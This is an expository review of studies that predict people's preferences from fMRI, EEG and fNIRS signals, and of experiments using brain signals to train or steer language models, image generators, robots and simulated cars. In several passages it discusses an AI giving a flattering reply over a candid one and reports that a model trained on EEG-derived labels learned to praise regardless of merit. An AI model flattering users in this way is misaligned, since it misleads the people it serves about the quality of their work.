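Levy and colleagues ran one of the first tests in 2011. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment and reanalyses its data. Twelve people lay in a scanner and looked at 20 goods, including CDs, books, posters and lottery tickets. They saw each good 12 times. To keep them alert, the researchers asked them once per good to choose between it and a sum of money. The analysis excluded these trials. The researchers did not tell participants that more choices would follow. After the scan, participants chose between every possible pair of goods twice, and received what they had picked in one randomly drawn pair.

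The researchers ranked the goods by how strongly each person's medial prefrontal cortex, an area that includes the vmPFC, had responded to them. Predicting that the person would choose the higher-ranked good in each pair was right for 56% of choices. Rankings based on the striatum were right 55% of the time, and rankings based on a visual area at the back of the brain, used as a control, were right 50% of the time. People made the same choice about 90% of the time when they saw a pair again, so they were not choosing at random, and the rankings left out most of what determined their choices.

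The predictions became more accurate as the goods got further apart in the ranking, reaching 83% for choices between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked goods. Each person had only one such pair and saw it twice, so the 83% figure rests on 24 choices and is weaker evidence than the general trend.

### Brain activity against prices and star ratings

Webb and colleagues used both the size and the direction of the difference in brain activity between two goods. When people saw a pair again, they changed 9.3% of their choices, and they did so less often when the difference in prefrontal activity was large. Brain activity therefore carries some information about how strong a preference is, and the comparisons used to train reward models leave that information out.

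They then fitted a model that predicts the probability of each choice from the difference in activity, with a separate slope for each person. They compared it with a model that used only each good's price and average Amazon star rating. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the choices people actually made. It also shows how often each model predicted correctly, meaning that it gave the chosen good a probability above 50%.

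| Information used | Average probability given to the actual choice | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal activity | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Price and star rating | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| All three | 69.6% | 71.0% |

Brain activity alone predicted choices less accurately than two numbers publicly listed on a shopping site, and the scans cost roughly $50,000. But adding brain activity to those numbers improved the predictions by five to six percentage points. Webb and colleagues suggest that brain activity contains information about the individual that those numbers lack. This is plausible, since a product's star rating is the same for everyone, whatever their tastes.

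The comparison still doesn't show that brain data adds anything to asking people what they want. The price and star rating describe what shoppers in general think of a CD, and the model did not include the participants' own ratings of how much they wanted each good. If it had, the brain data might not have improved the predictions.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because Webb and colleagues tested the models on the same choices they had used to fit them. For three of the 12 people, the fitted slope was negative, so the model predicted that they would choose the good that had activated their prefrontal cortex less. These three account for the rise from 56% in the original analysis to 60.3%. Their brains may respond that way, but fitting the slope's direction to each person's choices can also make noise look informative. Even if a person's activity were unrelated to her preferences,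 a model fitted this way to her choices among 20 goods would match about 56% of them on average.

Webb and colleagues report that their results held when they fitted the models on half of the data and tested them on the rest. This check is weaker than it sounds because there were only 20 goods and the same ones appear in both halves, so a chance match between activity and preference in one half tends to carry over to the other. A single slope for everybody also scored better than separate slopes on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

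### What measurement error does to a prediction

Webb and colleagues blame much of the poor performance on measurement error. Suppose that x is the brain activity of interest, and that the scanner records

m = x + u

where u is error unrelated to x. The reliability of the recording is the share of its variance that comes from x:

λ = Var(x) / [Var(x) + Var(u)]

Now suppose that how much a person wants an item depends on the activity, y = βx + ε, with ε standing for everything else. A researcher who doesn't know x has to estimate β from m. The slope she finds is

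Cov(m, y) / Var(m) = β Var(x) / [Var(x) + Var(u)] = λβ

The estimate shrinks by the reliability. If half of the recording's variance is error, the activity looks half as important as it is. The correlation shrinks too, though by less:

corr(m, y) = √λ × corr(x, y)

No correlation can exceed 1, so the recording's correlation with what the person wants cannot exceed √λ. More data gives a more precise estimate of the shrunken slope but does not undo the shrinking.

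Studies that look for valuation signals largely avoid this problem because they predict brain activity from value. Error in measuring the activity makes their estimates less certain but doesn't shrink the slope. The problem arises when someone predicts value from activity, as an AI developer would.

Published reliabilities for fMRI are low. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, pooled 90 experiments and found an average reliability of 0.397. With a reliability of λ = 0.4, a true slope of 1 would appear as 0.4, and no correlation could exceed √0.4, or about 0.63.

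These correlations can be converted into predictions. If values and recordings both follow a bell curve, the better of two items produces the higher reading with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation between the recording and value. At the maximum of 0.63, this gives 72%, so even activity that matched value perfectly would mislead the developer about more than a quarter of pairs. If the true correlation between activity and value is 0.5, a perfect scanner would be right 67% of the time. With λ = 0.4 the correlation falls to 0.32 and the success rate to 60%, which is about what these experiments find.

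This is only an illustration, because Elliott and colleagues measured whether the people who responded most strongly in one session also did so in the next. A developer instead needs to know whether one person's readings rank an AI's replies in the same order each time, and that reliability could be higher or lower than what they measured.

Averaging repeated readings makes the measurement more reliable. If a single reading has a reliability of 0.1, the average of 11 readings has a reliability of 0.55. Levy and colleagues could average 11 readings because people don't mind looking at a picture of a CD 11 times. But the writer will read each reply only once, and her reaction would change if she reread it.

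Webb and colleagues tried to correct for measurement error by using the fact that people saw each pair twice. The estimated effect of prefrontal activity rose about fivefold. They attributed over 95% of the variance in that activity to measurement error, an estimate they call an upper bound. The visual control region gave nearly the same result, which is another reason for caution. Its estimated effect rose from 0.05 to 0.25, though neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and its estimated error was as large. The method seems to count as error anything that makes a person choose consistently but does not appear in the recording. That includes signal lost to scanner noise, but also any reasons for the choice that the region never represented.

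Correcting the slope did not improve the predictions of people's choices, because it did not change which of two goods had produced more activity. The share predicted correctly stayed at 60.3%. The corrected model also underestimated how much larger prizes would raise demand for lottery tickets. Everyone preferred a ticket with a larger prize to the $10 ticket, but the model predicted from prefrontal activity that larger prizes would raise demand by only about 10%, compared with about 2% before the correction.

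### A hundred snacks and a surprise test

Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, ran a harder test by scanning people while they looked at pictures of 100 snacks without choosing anything. To hold participants' attention, the researchers told them they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the snacks. Participants learned only after the scan that they would be choosing between pairs. Levy and colleagues had mixed real choices into the viewing, which might have led people to treat every picture as something to buy. The snack experiment is therefore closer to the situation of an AI user who reads a reply without being asked to judge it.

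The researchers used activity from about 45,000 small cubes of tissue across each person's whole brain. With so many possible predictors, some will match the choices by chance, so they used a statistical method that keeps only a few. It kept 21 on average.

Their first attempt overstated how well brain activity predicts choices. Ten people chose between 200 pairs of snacks drawn at random, and the model predicted well over 80% of the choices it had not been fitted to. But most snacks appeared in several pairs, and among 45,000 cubes there is probably one that happened to be active only for pretzels. If a person usually chose pretzels in the pairs used to fit the model, that cube's activity could identify pretzels in a new pair, and the model could predict that she would choose them again. The model would then be predicting her choices from her other choices, using brain activity only to identify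 the snack.

For the remaining 17 people, each snack appeared in only one of 50 pairs. The model learned from 48 pairs and predicted the other two, and the researchers repeated this until they had a prediction for every pair. The average success rate fell to 61.3%. A company testing a headset on an AI's replies could easily make the same mistake by using the same replies in both training and testing.

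Accuracy differed widely between people. For nine of the 17, the predictions were reliably better than chance and were right 68% of the time. For the other eight, they were right about 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The model's own probabilities implied an accuracy of about 73% in both groups, so they didn't show which people it would fail on. Smith and colleagues found that inattention, weak preferences and head movement didn't explain the failures. A developer would therefore have to test the model on each user's known choices before relying on it, and might find that it doesn't work for about half of them.

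The model also did worse when the researchers restricted it to the vmPFC and ventral striatum. They point out that attention and arousal rise with value, so many regions can help with the prediction. Some of the 61% accuracy therefore probably comes from how interesting people found a snack.

Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) report a similar rate in *Appearance Matters*. They predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy, using patterns of fMRI activity in brain regions including a visual one.

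Smith and colleagues say they did not test whether brain activity adds anything to people's own reports. But they did ask participants to rate each snack from −3 to 3 at the end, and people had chosen the higher-rated snack in 85% to 90% of pairs. This comparison favors the ratings, because people gave them after choosing and may have wanted to seem consistent. Even so, the ratings matched choices more than 20 percentage points more often than predictions from brain activity did, and they took a few minutes to collect with a keypad.

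### Higher scores from EEG

Some EEG studies report far better results than these fMRI experiments. Bhushan, Saha and colleagues (2012), in *How We Choose One over Another*, showed people two computer-generated faces, one after the other, and asked which person they would rather approach and talk to. The faces in each pair matched in age, race, gender and how approachable other people had found them. A classifier predicted the choice from the first second of EEG after the second face appeared. Its accuracy was 74.3% when the researchers used the same classifier for everyone and 91.4% when they trained it separately for each person.

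There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Each person made only 39 choices, while the researchers had 7,680 possible features of the signal to choose from. They added features until accuracy on the test data stopped improving, so the test data were no longer unseen. With about eight test choices per person, it is easy to find features that fit them by luck. The 91.4% figure is more doubtful because it relies on the least data.

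The classifier may also have predicted choices from brain signals related to moving a hand. Each participant used one hand to choose the first face and the other to choose the second. People looked at a face for about a second and a half on average, so some were probably preparing to press during the second that the classifier analysed. A classifier trained on one person could learn to detect which hand that person was about to move. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this in their image experiment by leaving out the moment before each press.

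Even if the figures were right, they would describe people who were choosing, not people who were only looking. Bhushan and colleagues cite an earlier attempt that used single brain responses to predict which of two drinks people preferred, with 53.57% accuracy.

### When the researchers also ask

*When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) compared brain activity with self-reports. Thirty people each lay in a brain scanner, read 36 appeals for money to make documentary films from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and decided whether to fund each one. Each person had $5 to spend, and the researchers picked one of that person's decisions at random and carried it out. After the scan, participants rated how much they liked each project, how likely they thought it was to succeed and how it had made them feel.

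Activity in selected brain regions predicted 57.8% of each person's own decisions, and the ratings predicted 86.4%. Combining the two predicted 85.7%, so the brain data added nothing. The ratings again came after the decisions, which gave them an advantage.

We would expect a weak signal to add little to a strong one. Suppose that ratings and brain activity are both noisy measures of the same underlying value, with unrelated errors, and that ratings alone predict 86% of choices and brain activity alone predicts 58%. The best possible combination would predict about 86.1%. If the ratings predicted only 60% of choices, adding the same brain signal would raise the figure to about 62.5%, so brain signals help most where asking works badly.

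Asking works badly in some situations. People who answer hypothetical questions overstate what they would pay, and they also favour options that seem virtuous, according to a large literature that Smith and colleagues cite. The writer may be doing this when she says she wants candour. Neither the snack experiment nor the crowdfunding experiment was designed to test such a case, because few people feel pressure to misreport which snack they like.

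A speed-dating experiment comes closer and avoids the problem of ratings given after the choice. Ito, Yoshida and colleagues (2020, *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression*) scanned 40 people while they looked at photographs of more than 60 people they were about to meet. The participants only had to press a button when a face appeared. After the scan, they rated how attractive each person was, how much they liked the face, how much they wanted to talk to the person and how the person would see them. The speed dates began about six days later, on average. Participants talked to each person for three minutes, then chose at least half of them as people they would like to talk to more.

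Activity in the vmPFC rose with how much participants liked a face, even before anyone had asked them to judge it. Their earlier ratings predicted whom they chose, with each extra unit on a combined score for how much they liked a person raising the odds of choosing that person by about 28%. Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum did not detectably predict choices, either alone or alongside the ratings, and including it in the model did not change the ratings' effect.

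This is evidence against added value in a case where the person later learns more and chooses again, as the writer does when her editor reads the draft. But it does not rule out a small benefit, because the estimate for the ventral striatum was 0.09, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.19. In an earlier study by Zerubavel and colleagues, activity in the same two regions did predict whom people would later like. Ito and colleagues used the locations from that study and still found no effect.

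### Forecasting a crowd

The crowdfunding experiment's title refers to a different result, on forecasting which projects the public would fund. The researchers chose projects that were still raising money so they could see the outcomes a few weeks later, which they then tried to forecast from the 30 participants' averages. In the table, "behaviour" means ratings alone in the first row, and ratings together with funding decisions in the second. The replication had 32 new participants and 36 projects, and collected fewer ratings.

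| What was predicted | Behaviour | Brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own decisions | 86.4% | 57.8% | 85.7% |
| Funding on the internet | 52.9% | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| Funding on the internet (replication) | 55.8% | 61.1% | 59.3% |

Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, predicted the internet outcomes better than chance, while participants' behaviour did not. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex had helped to predict participants' own decisions but did not help to forecast the public's. Genevsky and colleagues propose that the accumbens produces a quick emotional reaction that many people share, which the prefrontal cortex then combines with considerations that differ from person to person.

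The replication makes this result hard to dismiss as luck, but the type of picture a project used also predicted funding well. In the main study, which had 12 projects of each type, the public funded 83% of projects whose picture showed a face, 50% of those with a picture of text and 17% of those with a picture of a place. A rule that backed the faces and rejected the places would have been right about 20 of those 24 projects. With coin tosses for the rest, it would have been right about 26 of 36, or 72%. The comparison favors the rule, since nobody knew it in advance, and the researchers say their findings held when they took the type of picture into account. But it does suggest that a much cheaper method might beat the 59% accuracy of the brain data.

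Forecasting a crowd differs from reading one person because averaging removes what is individual. A participant's response to a project can be divided into three parts:

response = shared reaction + personal reaction + noise

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these parts have variances of 1, 4 and 15. In one person's reading, the shared reaction accounts for 5% of the variance and the personal reaction for 20%. Averaging readings from 30 people leaves the shared variance unchanged and divides the other two by 30, so the shared reaction accounts for about 61% of the variance in the average and the personal reactions for about 8%. The average is a much better guide to what people in general like, but it loses most of the information about how individuals differ.

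The snack experiment supports the same conclusion. When Smith and colleagues averaged brain activity across all 27 people, they correctly predicted 73% of the time whether the group's average rating of a new snack was above or below the median, compared with 61.3% for individual choices. The rate fell to about 60% when they trained the model on half of the people and tested it on the other half, so even shared reactions carried over only partly to a new group.

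The behavioural forecast failed because the participants were a poor sample of the people who fund films on Kickstarter, but their ratings were an excellent guide to what they themselves wanted to fund. A single participant's brain activity could classify other people's funding decisions on the site better than chance, with accuracy between 55.5% and 80.5% depending on the participant.

Such a forecast might help a company learn which of two replies most users will like, but using it to overrule an individual would be a mistake. If a participant had declined to fund a film, and accumbens activity had correctly forecast that the public would fund it, a developer who trusted her brain activity over her answer would have spent her $5 on a film she didn't want.

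## Can brain signals already steer an AI system?

Brain signals have already steered AI systems in small experiments. Researchers have used EEG to label training data for a language model, to decide when an image generator should try again, and to reward simulated robots and cars. It is less clear whether the recordings improved these systems' performance, because most of the experiments did not compare results with and without them.

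### Training a language model on readers' EEG

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) report what they describe as the first test of EEG as a substitute for human labels in aligning a language model. They used existing recordings of EEG and eye movements from 12 people who read 400 sentences from film reviews (140 positive, 137 neutral and 123 negative). Participants read one sentence at a time and tried to judge its sentiment.

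Harada and Oseki paired positive sentences with neutral and negative ones, and marked the positive sentence in each pair as preferred. They then trained a decoder to score the preferred sentence higher. The decoder was itself a language model, Llama-3-8B, altered to produce a single score. For each word, it received a numerical representation of the word and 840 numbers describing the reader's EEG while her eyes rested on it. Training minimised

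log(1 + e^−(s_preferred − s_other))

where s is the decoder's score. This is the same rule that developers use to fit a reward model to people's comparisons. The table shows how often two versions of the decoder scored the preferred sentence higher, in pairs of sentences they had not met in training.

| Input to the decoder | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% | 79.1% |
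| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

The bottom row shows that the decoder did not improve just because it received more numbers. The gain over text alone measures what the EEG adds to the sentence, which was 3.6 percentage points for the first version.

However, the text-only decoder was a weak comparison because it had only about 360 sentences to learn from. Harada and Oseki used two other text-only models, GPT-4o and a sentiment classifier, to rate how positive the finished language model's writing was. Models good enough to rate that writing could probably have labelled the sentences too, and EEG might have added nothing to their labels.

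The gain may also come partly from eye movements. The researchers divided the EEG according to how long the reader looked at each word, and random noise does not reproduce that timing. A fairer control would give the decoder either the eye movements alone or the EEG from a different sentence. The same collection contains the eye movements, which are cheaper to record than EEG. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a reward model that uses gaze and mouse movements as feedback on a language model's answers.

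### From a decoder's score to a trained model

The decoder's output reaches the language model only as a label. The decoder scores two sentences, and the researchers call the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected". They then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

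As before, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give a sentence. β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen sentence and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to log 4, or about 1.39, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

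EEG can therefore affect the language model only by changing which sentence counts as chosen. Harada and Oseki compared EEG with human ratings and with the text-only decoder, using the 506 pairs for which they had ratings. All the resulting models were versions of GPT-2-large, a small model by current standards. The one trained with EEG wrote more positive reviews than the untrained model, and did about as well as the others or slightly better. The similar performance is not surprising, because adding EEG would have corrected only about 18 labels if the accuracies in the table held for these pairs.

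In this experiment, "preferred" meant "more positive" according to labels that came with the sentences, regardless of which sentence the reader liked more. A reader who enjoys a harsh review of a bad film would still count as preferring bland praise. The trained model learned to praise. Given the opening of a scathing review, "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us", it continued with "Absolutely!" and complimented the cast. If the writer gave her draft to a model trained this way, it would probably praise her second chapter no matter how much it dragged.

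This method would also be expensive to scale up, because somebody wearing an EEG cap has to read every sentence that the decoder labels. The gaze and mouse model also needs a person to read every sentence, but part of its equipment is more widely available, since most people already own a mouse.

### An image generator that checks for dissatisfaction

Zhang and colleagues used their satisfaction decoder while the AI was running and left the AI's parameters unchanged. The decoder was right about 81% of the time. It was most accurate on the EEG from one to two seconds before the button press. Its accuracy fell the most, to about 76%, when the researchers removed the electrodes over the front of the head. Both results suggest that it was detecting an evaluation rather than preparation to move the hand.

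The 81% figure excludes images on which people wavered. The researchers explain that an undecided person's brain response is not distinct enough to decode. The decoder would therefore probably do worse on hesitant judgements, where a second source of evidence would help most. When people are sure and able to press a button, they can report their satisfaction directly and will be right more often than the decoder.

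The loop works as follows:

1. The image generator makes an image from the user's prompt.
2. The user looks at it, and the decoder estimates from her EEG the probability that she is satisfied.
3. If the probability is at least 50%, the system accepts the image and stops.
4. Otherwise, a second AI model compares the image with the original prompt, looks for defects, and rewrites the prompt. The generator then makes a new image, and the loop repeats, with at most five rewrites.

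For each image, the EEG indicates only whether to stop or try again. The second model selects what to change, and its only information about the user is her prompt.

Five people then judged whether the images were satisfying. The table shows the results for four of the seven generators.

| Generator | First image satisfying | Final image satisfying |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3% | 27.6% |
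| Qwen-image-plus | 39.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.8% | 92.4% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58.1% | 95.2% |

These are large improvements, but the researchers compared the final images only with the first ones. They did not test a system that always rewrote the prompt, or one that rewrote it at random. If each rewrite fixed a quarter of the unsatisfying images and never spoiled a satisfying one, five automatic rewrites would raise the satisfaction rate from 65% to about 92% without any EEG, which matches the result for GPT-4o Image.

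The decoder could also have produced much of the gain. Suppose instead that rewriting is useless, so every new image has the same 65% chance of satisfying the user. A decoder that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the user is satisfied, would still raise the success rate to about 88%, because it would usually stop at a good image. The published figures for GPT-4o Image are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

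For Stable Diffusion XL, the rewrites probably improved the images, because stopping at the right moment is unlikely to explain the whole gain. If every image had a 3.3% chance of being satisfying, even a perfect detector would find a satisfying one among six only about 18% of the time, but the loop reached 27.6%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady rise in quality over five rounds shows that EEG guides the improvement. But quality would also rise steadily if the second model fixed a few more defects each time without any EEG. It would also be useful to compare EEG with an automatic checker. Many prompts had requirements that a program could check, such as including seven ice cubes and three coins in an image, and systems that revise their own answers often use another model to decide when to stop.

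People who cannot speak or move might still find the system useful without these comparisons. But the researchers note that the decoder has limited performance on new users without calibration, and to calibrate it, the user needs a reliable way to indicate which images satisfy her.

*MindPilot* also puts EEG and an image generator in a loop, but it searches for images that produce a chosen brain response. Success therefore means that the images changed someone's brain activity, which is different from satisfying that person.

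### Combining EEG with reward models and clicks

Another project tested whether EEG improves on existing reward models. For *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a dataset released in 2026, researchers recorded the EEG of 21 people as they compared pairs of answers from AI models that handle both images and text. The recordings predicted preferences better than random noise did, and were more informative about people's own preferences than about AI-generated labels. But combining EEG with already trained reward models worked no better than using the reward models alone.

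This result is consistent with the 3.6-point gain in the film-review experiment, because a reward model trained on many comparisons is a much stronger baseline than a decoder trained on a few hundred sentences. The researchers call their attempt exploratory, so combining brain signals with the reward model in a better way might still help.

The results are more encouraging for web search. *Relevance Feedback with Brain Signals* (2023) describes a laboratory study that combined EEG with clicks to reorder search results. The study also used a standard shortcut that treats the top results as relevant before the user has clicked on anything. Brain signals were especially helpful after "bad clicks", when a misleading headline had led the user to a page that wasn't useful. They also gave some information about results the user hadn't clicked on.

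This is one of the few tests of whether brain signals add information beyond a person's choices, and it found that they help when those choices are misleading. A signal that is easier to collect might reveal some of the same mistakes, since a user who returns to the search results within seconds probably did not find what she wanted.

Brain signals may also reveal preferences that people do not report. *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* (2024) describes a system that used EEG to steer an image generator towards faces a particular person found attractive. The same researchers report that brain responses contained preference information even when participants said they had no preference. However, this information correlated with the group's preferences, so it may reflect a reaction that most people share, like the accumbens activity that forecast crowdfunding. If so,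 it is weak evidence that a particular participant has a hidden preference.

### The brain's response to a mistake

Most work on steering robots with brain signals uses the error-related potential. This is a characteristic, involuntary change in scalp voltage that occurs within a fraction of a second after a person notices a mistake.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, turned this response into a reward for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability p that a person would perceive the arm's latest action as a mistake. The arm's total reward was

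r_task + α(0.5 − p)

where r_task rewards finishing the task and penalises collisions. An action that the decoder considers 90% likely to be a mistake therefore costs the arm 0.4α.

Without EEG, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. With α set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the success rates were 33%, 30%, 37%, 26% and 14%, respectively. Moderate use of EEG seemed to help, but heavy use seemed to hurt, perhaps because it made the arm too cautious. However, the results varied by around 40 percentage points between runs, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

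An earlier experiment, reported in Kim, Shin and Lee's *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), found a larger effect. Late in training, a robot trained without EEG never succeeded, one trained with EEG succeeded 39% of the time, and one that also received a hand-designed reward for following a good path succeeded 54% of the time. The highest of the three EEG weights tested, 0.7, worked best. The two experiments used different formulas and training lengths, so their weights are not directly comparable. Still, a developer would have to find the right weight for each system.

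A more serious problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm. Both experiments replayed recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot. For the feedback to be informative, the program would have to replay a response to a mistake whenever the simulated arm made one, so it would already need another way to identify mistakes. Neither paper explains how the researchers matched the recordings to the arm's actions. If they did match them, the experiments show that a robot can learn from a noisy version of information the program already had. Otherwise, the EEG contained no information about the arm's behaviour, and any improvement had another cause.

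The improvement could have another cause, because extra rewards can change how much a robot explores even when they are meaningless. The obvious control is to replay the same recordings in a random order as sham feedback, but neither experiment included it. If sham feedback had helped as much as real feedback, the improvement could not be attributed to information in the brain signals.

### Predicting a driver's surprise from images

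Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded people responding to the task the AI would later learn. They recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator and analysed the EEG of 20, after excluding those who felt motion sick or were not engaged enough. In one scenario, a car in front braked at unpredictable moments. About 300 to 500 milliseconds later, the drivers' EEG showed a peak called the P3, which is known to grow with surprise and effort. The peak was larger when people braked themselves than when an AI system did it for them.

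The researchers then trained a network to predict from images of the road whether the peak would be large or small, and it was right 82% of the time. They subtracted the network's prediction from the reward while training a self-driving system in the simulator, so the car learned to avoid situations that would probably startle or strain a driver. Because the network needs only images, nobody had to wear a cap while the car learned, which removes the main obstacle to using EEG on a large scale.

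They also trained a conventional reward model on 2,000 comparisons between video clips, which took three people about ten hours to make. The table shows the driving scores, out of 100, and how much they varied across five training runs.

| Reward used in training | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Task reward and human comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
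| Task reward and predicted EEG | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

EEG did better than human comparisons in both scenarios, but the evidence for an advantage is weak. If the spreads are standard deviations, the 13-point gap in emergency braking has a standard error of about 22 points. Zhuang and colleagues also didn't combine the two sources, so the experiment tests whether EEG can replace comparisons, not whether it adds to them.

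Their network may also have learned something simpler than the driver's state of mind. Drivers' peaks were larger when they had to brake hard, so a network could predict them by recognising that the car in front was close or slowing down. A programmer could write a penalty for getting too close without recording anyone's brain. To find out whether EEG mattered, the researchers could have trained the same network to detect when the car in front was braking and used its output as the penalty.

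### Reading a watcher's blood oxygen

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used fNIRS, which responds more slowly than EEG but tolerates more movement. Their 25 participants wore a headband while watching or controlling a simulated robot, a simulated moon lander, or the game Flappy Bird. While people watched, the researchers made the computer player start failing at random moments. They then trained decoders to tell good performance from bad.

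The decoder was evaluated by its F1 score, which falls when it misses failures or raises false alarms. Across tasks, it averaged 0.67 when distinguishing two levels of performance (guessing scores 0.50) and 0.46 when distinguishing three (guessing scores 0.33). For people whose data was not used in training, the two-level scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.54, which is close to guessing. Calibrating the decoder with a fifth of the new person's data raised these scores to between 0.52 and 0.57.

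Even the 0.67 may be too high. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of five to seven seconds that started only one or two seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If some neighbours ended up in the training data and others in the test data, much of the test data had already been used to train the decoder. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same participants, gave higher scores, including 77% for two levels, but the later analysis is fuller and a better guide.

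The researchers have not yet used these signals to train an agent. Their labels also describe how well the computer played rather than what the viewer wanted. Some participants found the game boring, and a bored viewer might have enjoyed a spectacular crash.

### Why a mistake is easier to detect than a preference

A mistake such as a robot dropping a can happens at a particular moment, so the researchers can align hundreds of recordings to that moment and learn what the brain's response looks like. But the writer's opinion of a reply forms over several paragraphs. She may like the opening, lose patience in the middle and change her mind at the end, and nothing in the recording marks when these changes happen.

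People also agree about many mistakes. Almost everyone who watches a robot knock over a bottle sees that it has gone wrong, so researchers can label the recordings without asking the viewers and train decoders on many people at once. In the July 2025 robot experiment, decoders trained on 11 people were typically right 70% to 90% of the time about the twelfth, although they did little better than guessing for some people. Preferences for writing feedback differ between people, so one person's recordings are less useful for predicting what another wants.

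A preference also involves a comparison. To detect that the writer would rather have the candid reply, a decoder must measure how much she values it relative to the flattering one. An error signal only rules out what just happened. Ruling out one option is often enough for a robot with a few possible movements, but there are countless ways to rewrite a rejected reply.

Error signals can also mislead because they depend on what a person expects. If the writer expects praise, a candid reply might surprise her and produce a brain signal that looks like her response to a mistake, even though she asked for candour. The signal would be more useful if the AI had plainly misunderstood her, for example by commenting on the wrong chapter. The AI could then stop and ask what she meant.

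### How much the signals add

Most of these experiments compare neural feedback with no feedback or with another kind of feedback. Only three tested whether neural signals add to the information a developer would already have. In those three, EEG improved a weak text-only decoder by a few points, did not improve existing reward models, and helped reorder search results, especially when a click was misleading. We would expect this pattern from a weak signal.

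None of the three shows that EEG could correct a preference that a person would later regret. The search result comes closest, but a user who clicks on a misleading headline usually discovers her mistake while she is reading and the device is still recording. The writer enjoys the flattering reply when she reads it. If she regrets choosing it only a month later, when her editor complains about the second chapter, she may have felt no disappointment while the EEG was recording.

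## Can a decoder trained on people's answers correct those answers?

A developer would like the decoder to warn the AI when the writer picks the flattering reply and is going to regret it. But the decoder learned what brain activity means from answers like hers, so it is not obvious how it could show that one of those answers was wrong.

### The calibration problem

The problem can be stated as an argument in four steps:

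1. A decoder learns what brain activity means from people's choices or ratings.
2. Researchers measure its accuracy by how often it agrees with further choices or ratings of the same kind.
3. Whenever the decoder and an answer disagree, this standard counts the decoder as wrong.
4. So the decoder cannot show that the person was wrong.

*On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives the best support for step 1. Neuroscientists treat brain activity as a sign of pleasure only because people consistently choose what produces it or report pleasure when it occurs. Bernheim, an economist who later worked on the snack experiment, argues that if researchers identified a signal by its match with choices, using it to correct what people say amounts to trusting choices over statements. If they identified it by its match with statements, it is hard to see how it could show that a statement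 is unreliable.

In the writer's case, a decoder trained on clicks would correct her request for candour towards flattery, while one trained on statements would favour candour. By choosing the training data, the developer has largely decided whether to believe clicks or statements before the writer puts on the headset.

Some decoders are trained on facts instead of people's answers. In the robot experiments, for example, researchers could see when the robot had made a mistake. Step 1 doesn't apply to those decoders, but they detect that something happened, not that a person wanted it.

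Developers could drop the habit described in step 2. They could train a decoder on clicks and test it against what people say a month later. If it predicted the later answers better than the clicks did, it would have corrected some of the clicks. The developer would still be relying on an answer, but one the person gave with more experience.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because a decoder can be more accurate than the answers that trained it. For example, the writer might rate 1,000 replies as useful or not, and press the wrong button for 200 of them at random. If her brain activity while she reads is unrelated to which presses are wrong, the decoder can learn only her real opinions. With enough data, it might predict them perfectly. It would then match 800 of her presses and score 80%, and its 200 apparent errors would be the replies for which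 she pressed the wrong button.

The developer could not tell this from the score alone. A decoder would also score 80% if her presses were all correct and the decoder was wrong a fifth of the time, or if both were right about 89% of the time and their errors were unrelated. To find out which is true, the developer needs more evidence, such as a second set of her ratings of the same replies.

Systematic mistakes are much harder to correct. If the writer presses "useful" whenever a reply praises her, the decoder learns that her brain's response to praise means "useful". More data of the same kind only makes the decoder reproduce the mistake more reliably. If her choice of the flattering reply is a mistake, it is probably one of this kind.

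### Training where the answers are trustworthy

A developer could try to avoid systematic mistakes by training the decoder on other topics. The writer may be vain about her draft but judge recipes and spreadsheet formulas well. A decoder trained on her reactions to recipes and formulas might then also work on her reactions to comments on her draft.

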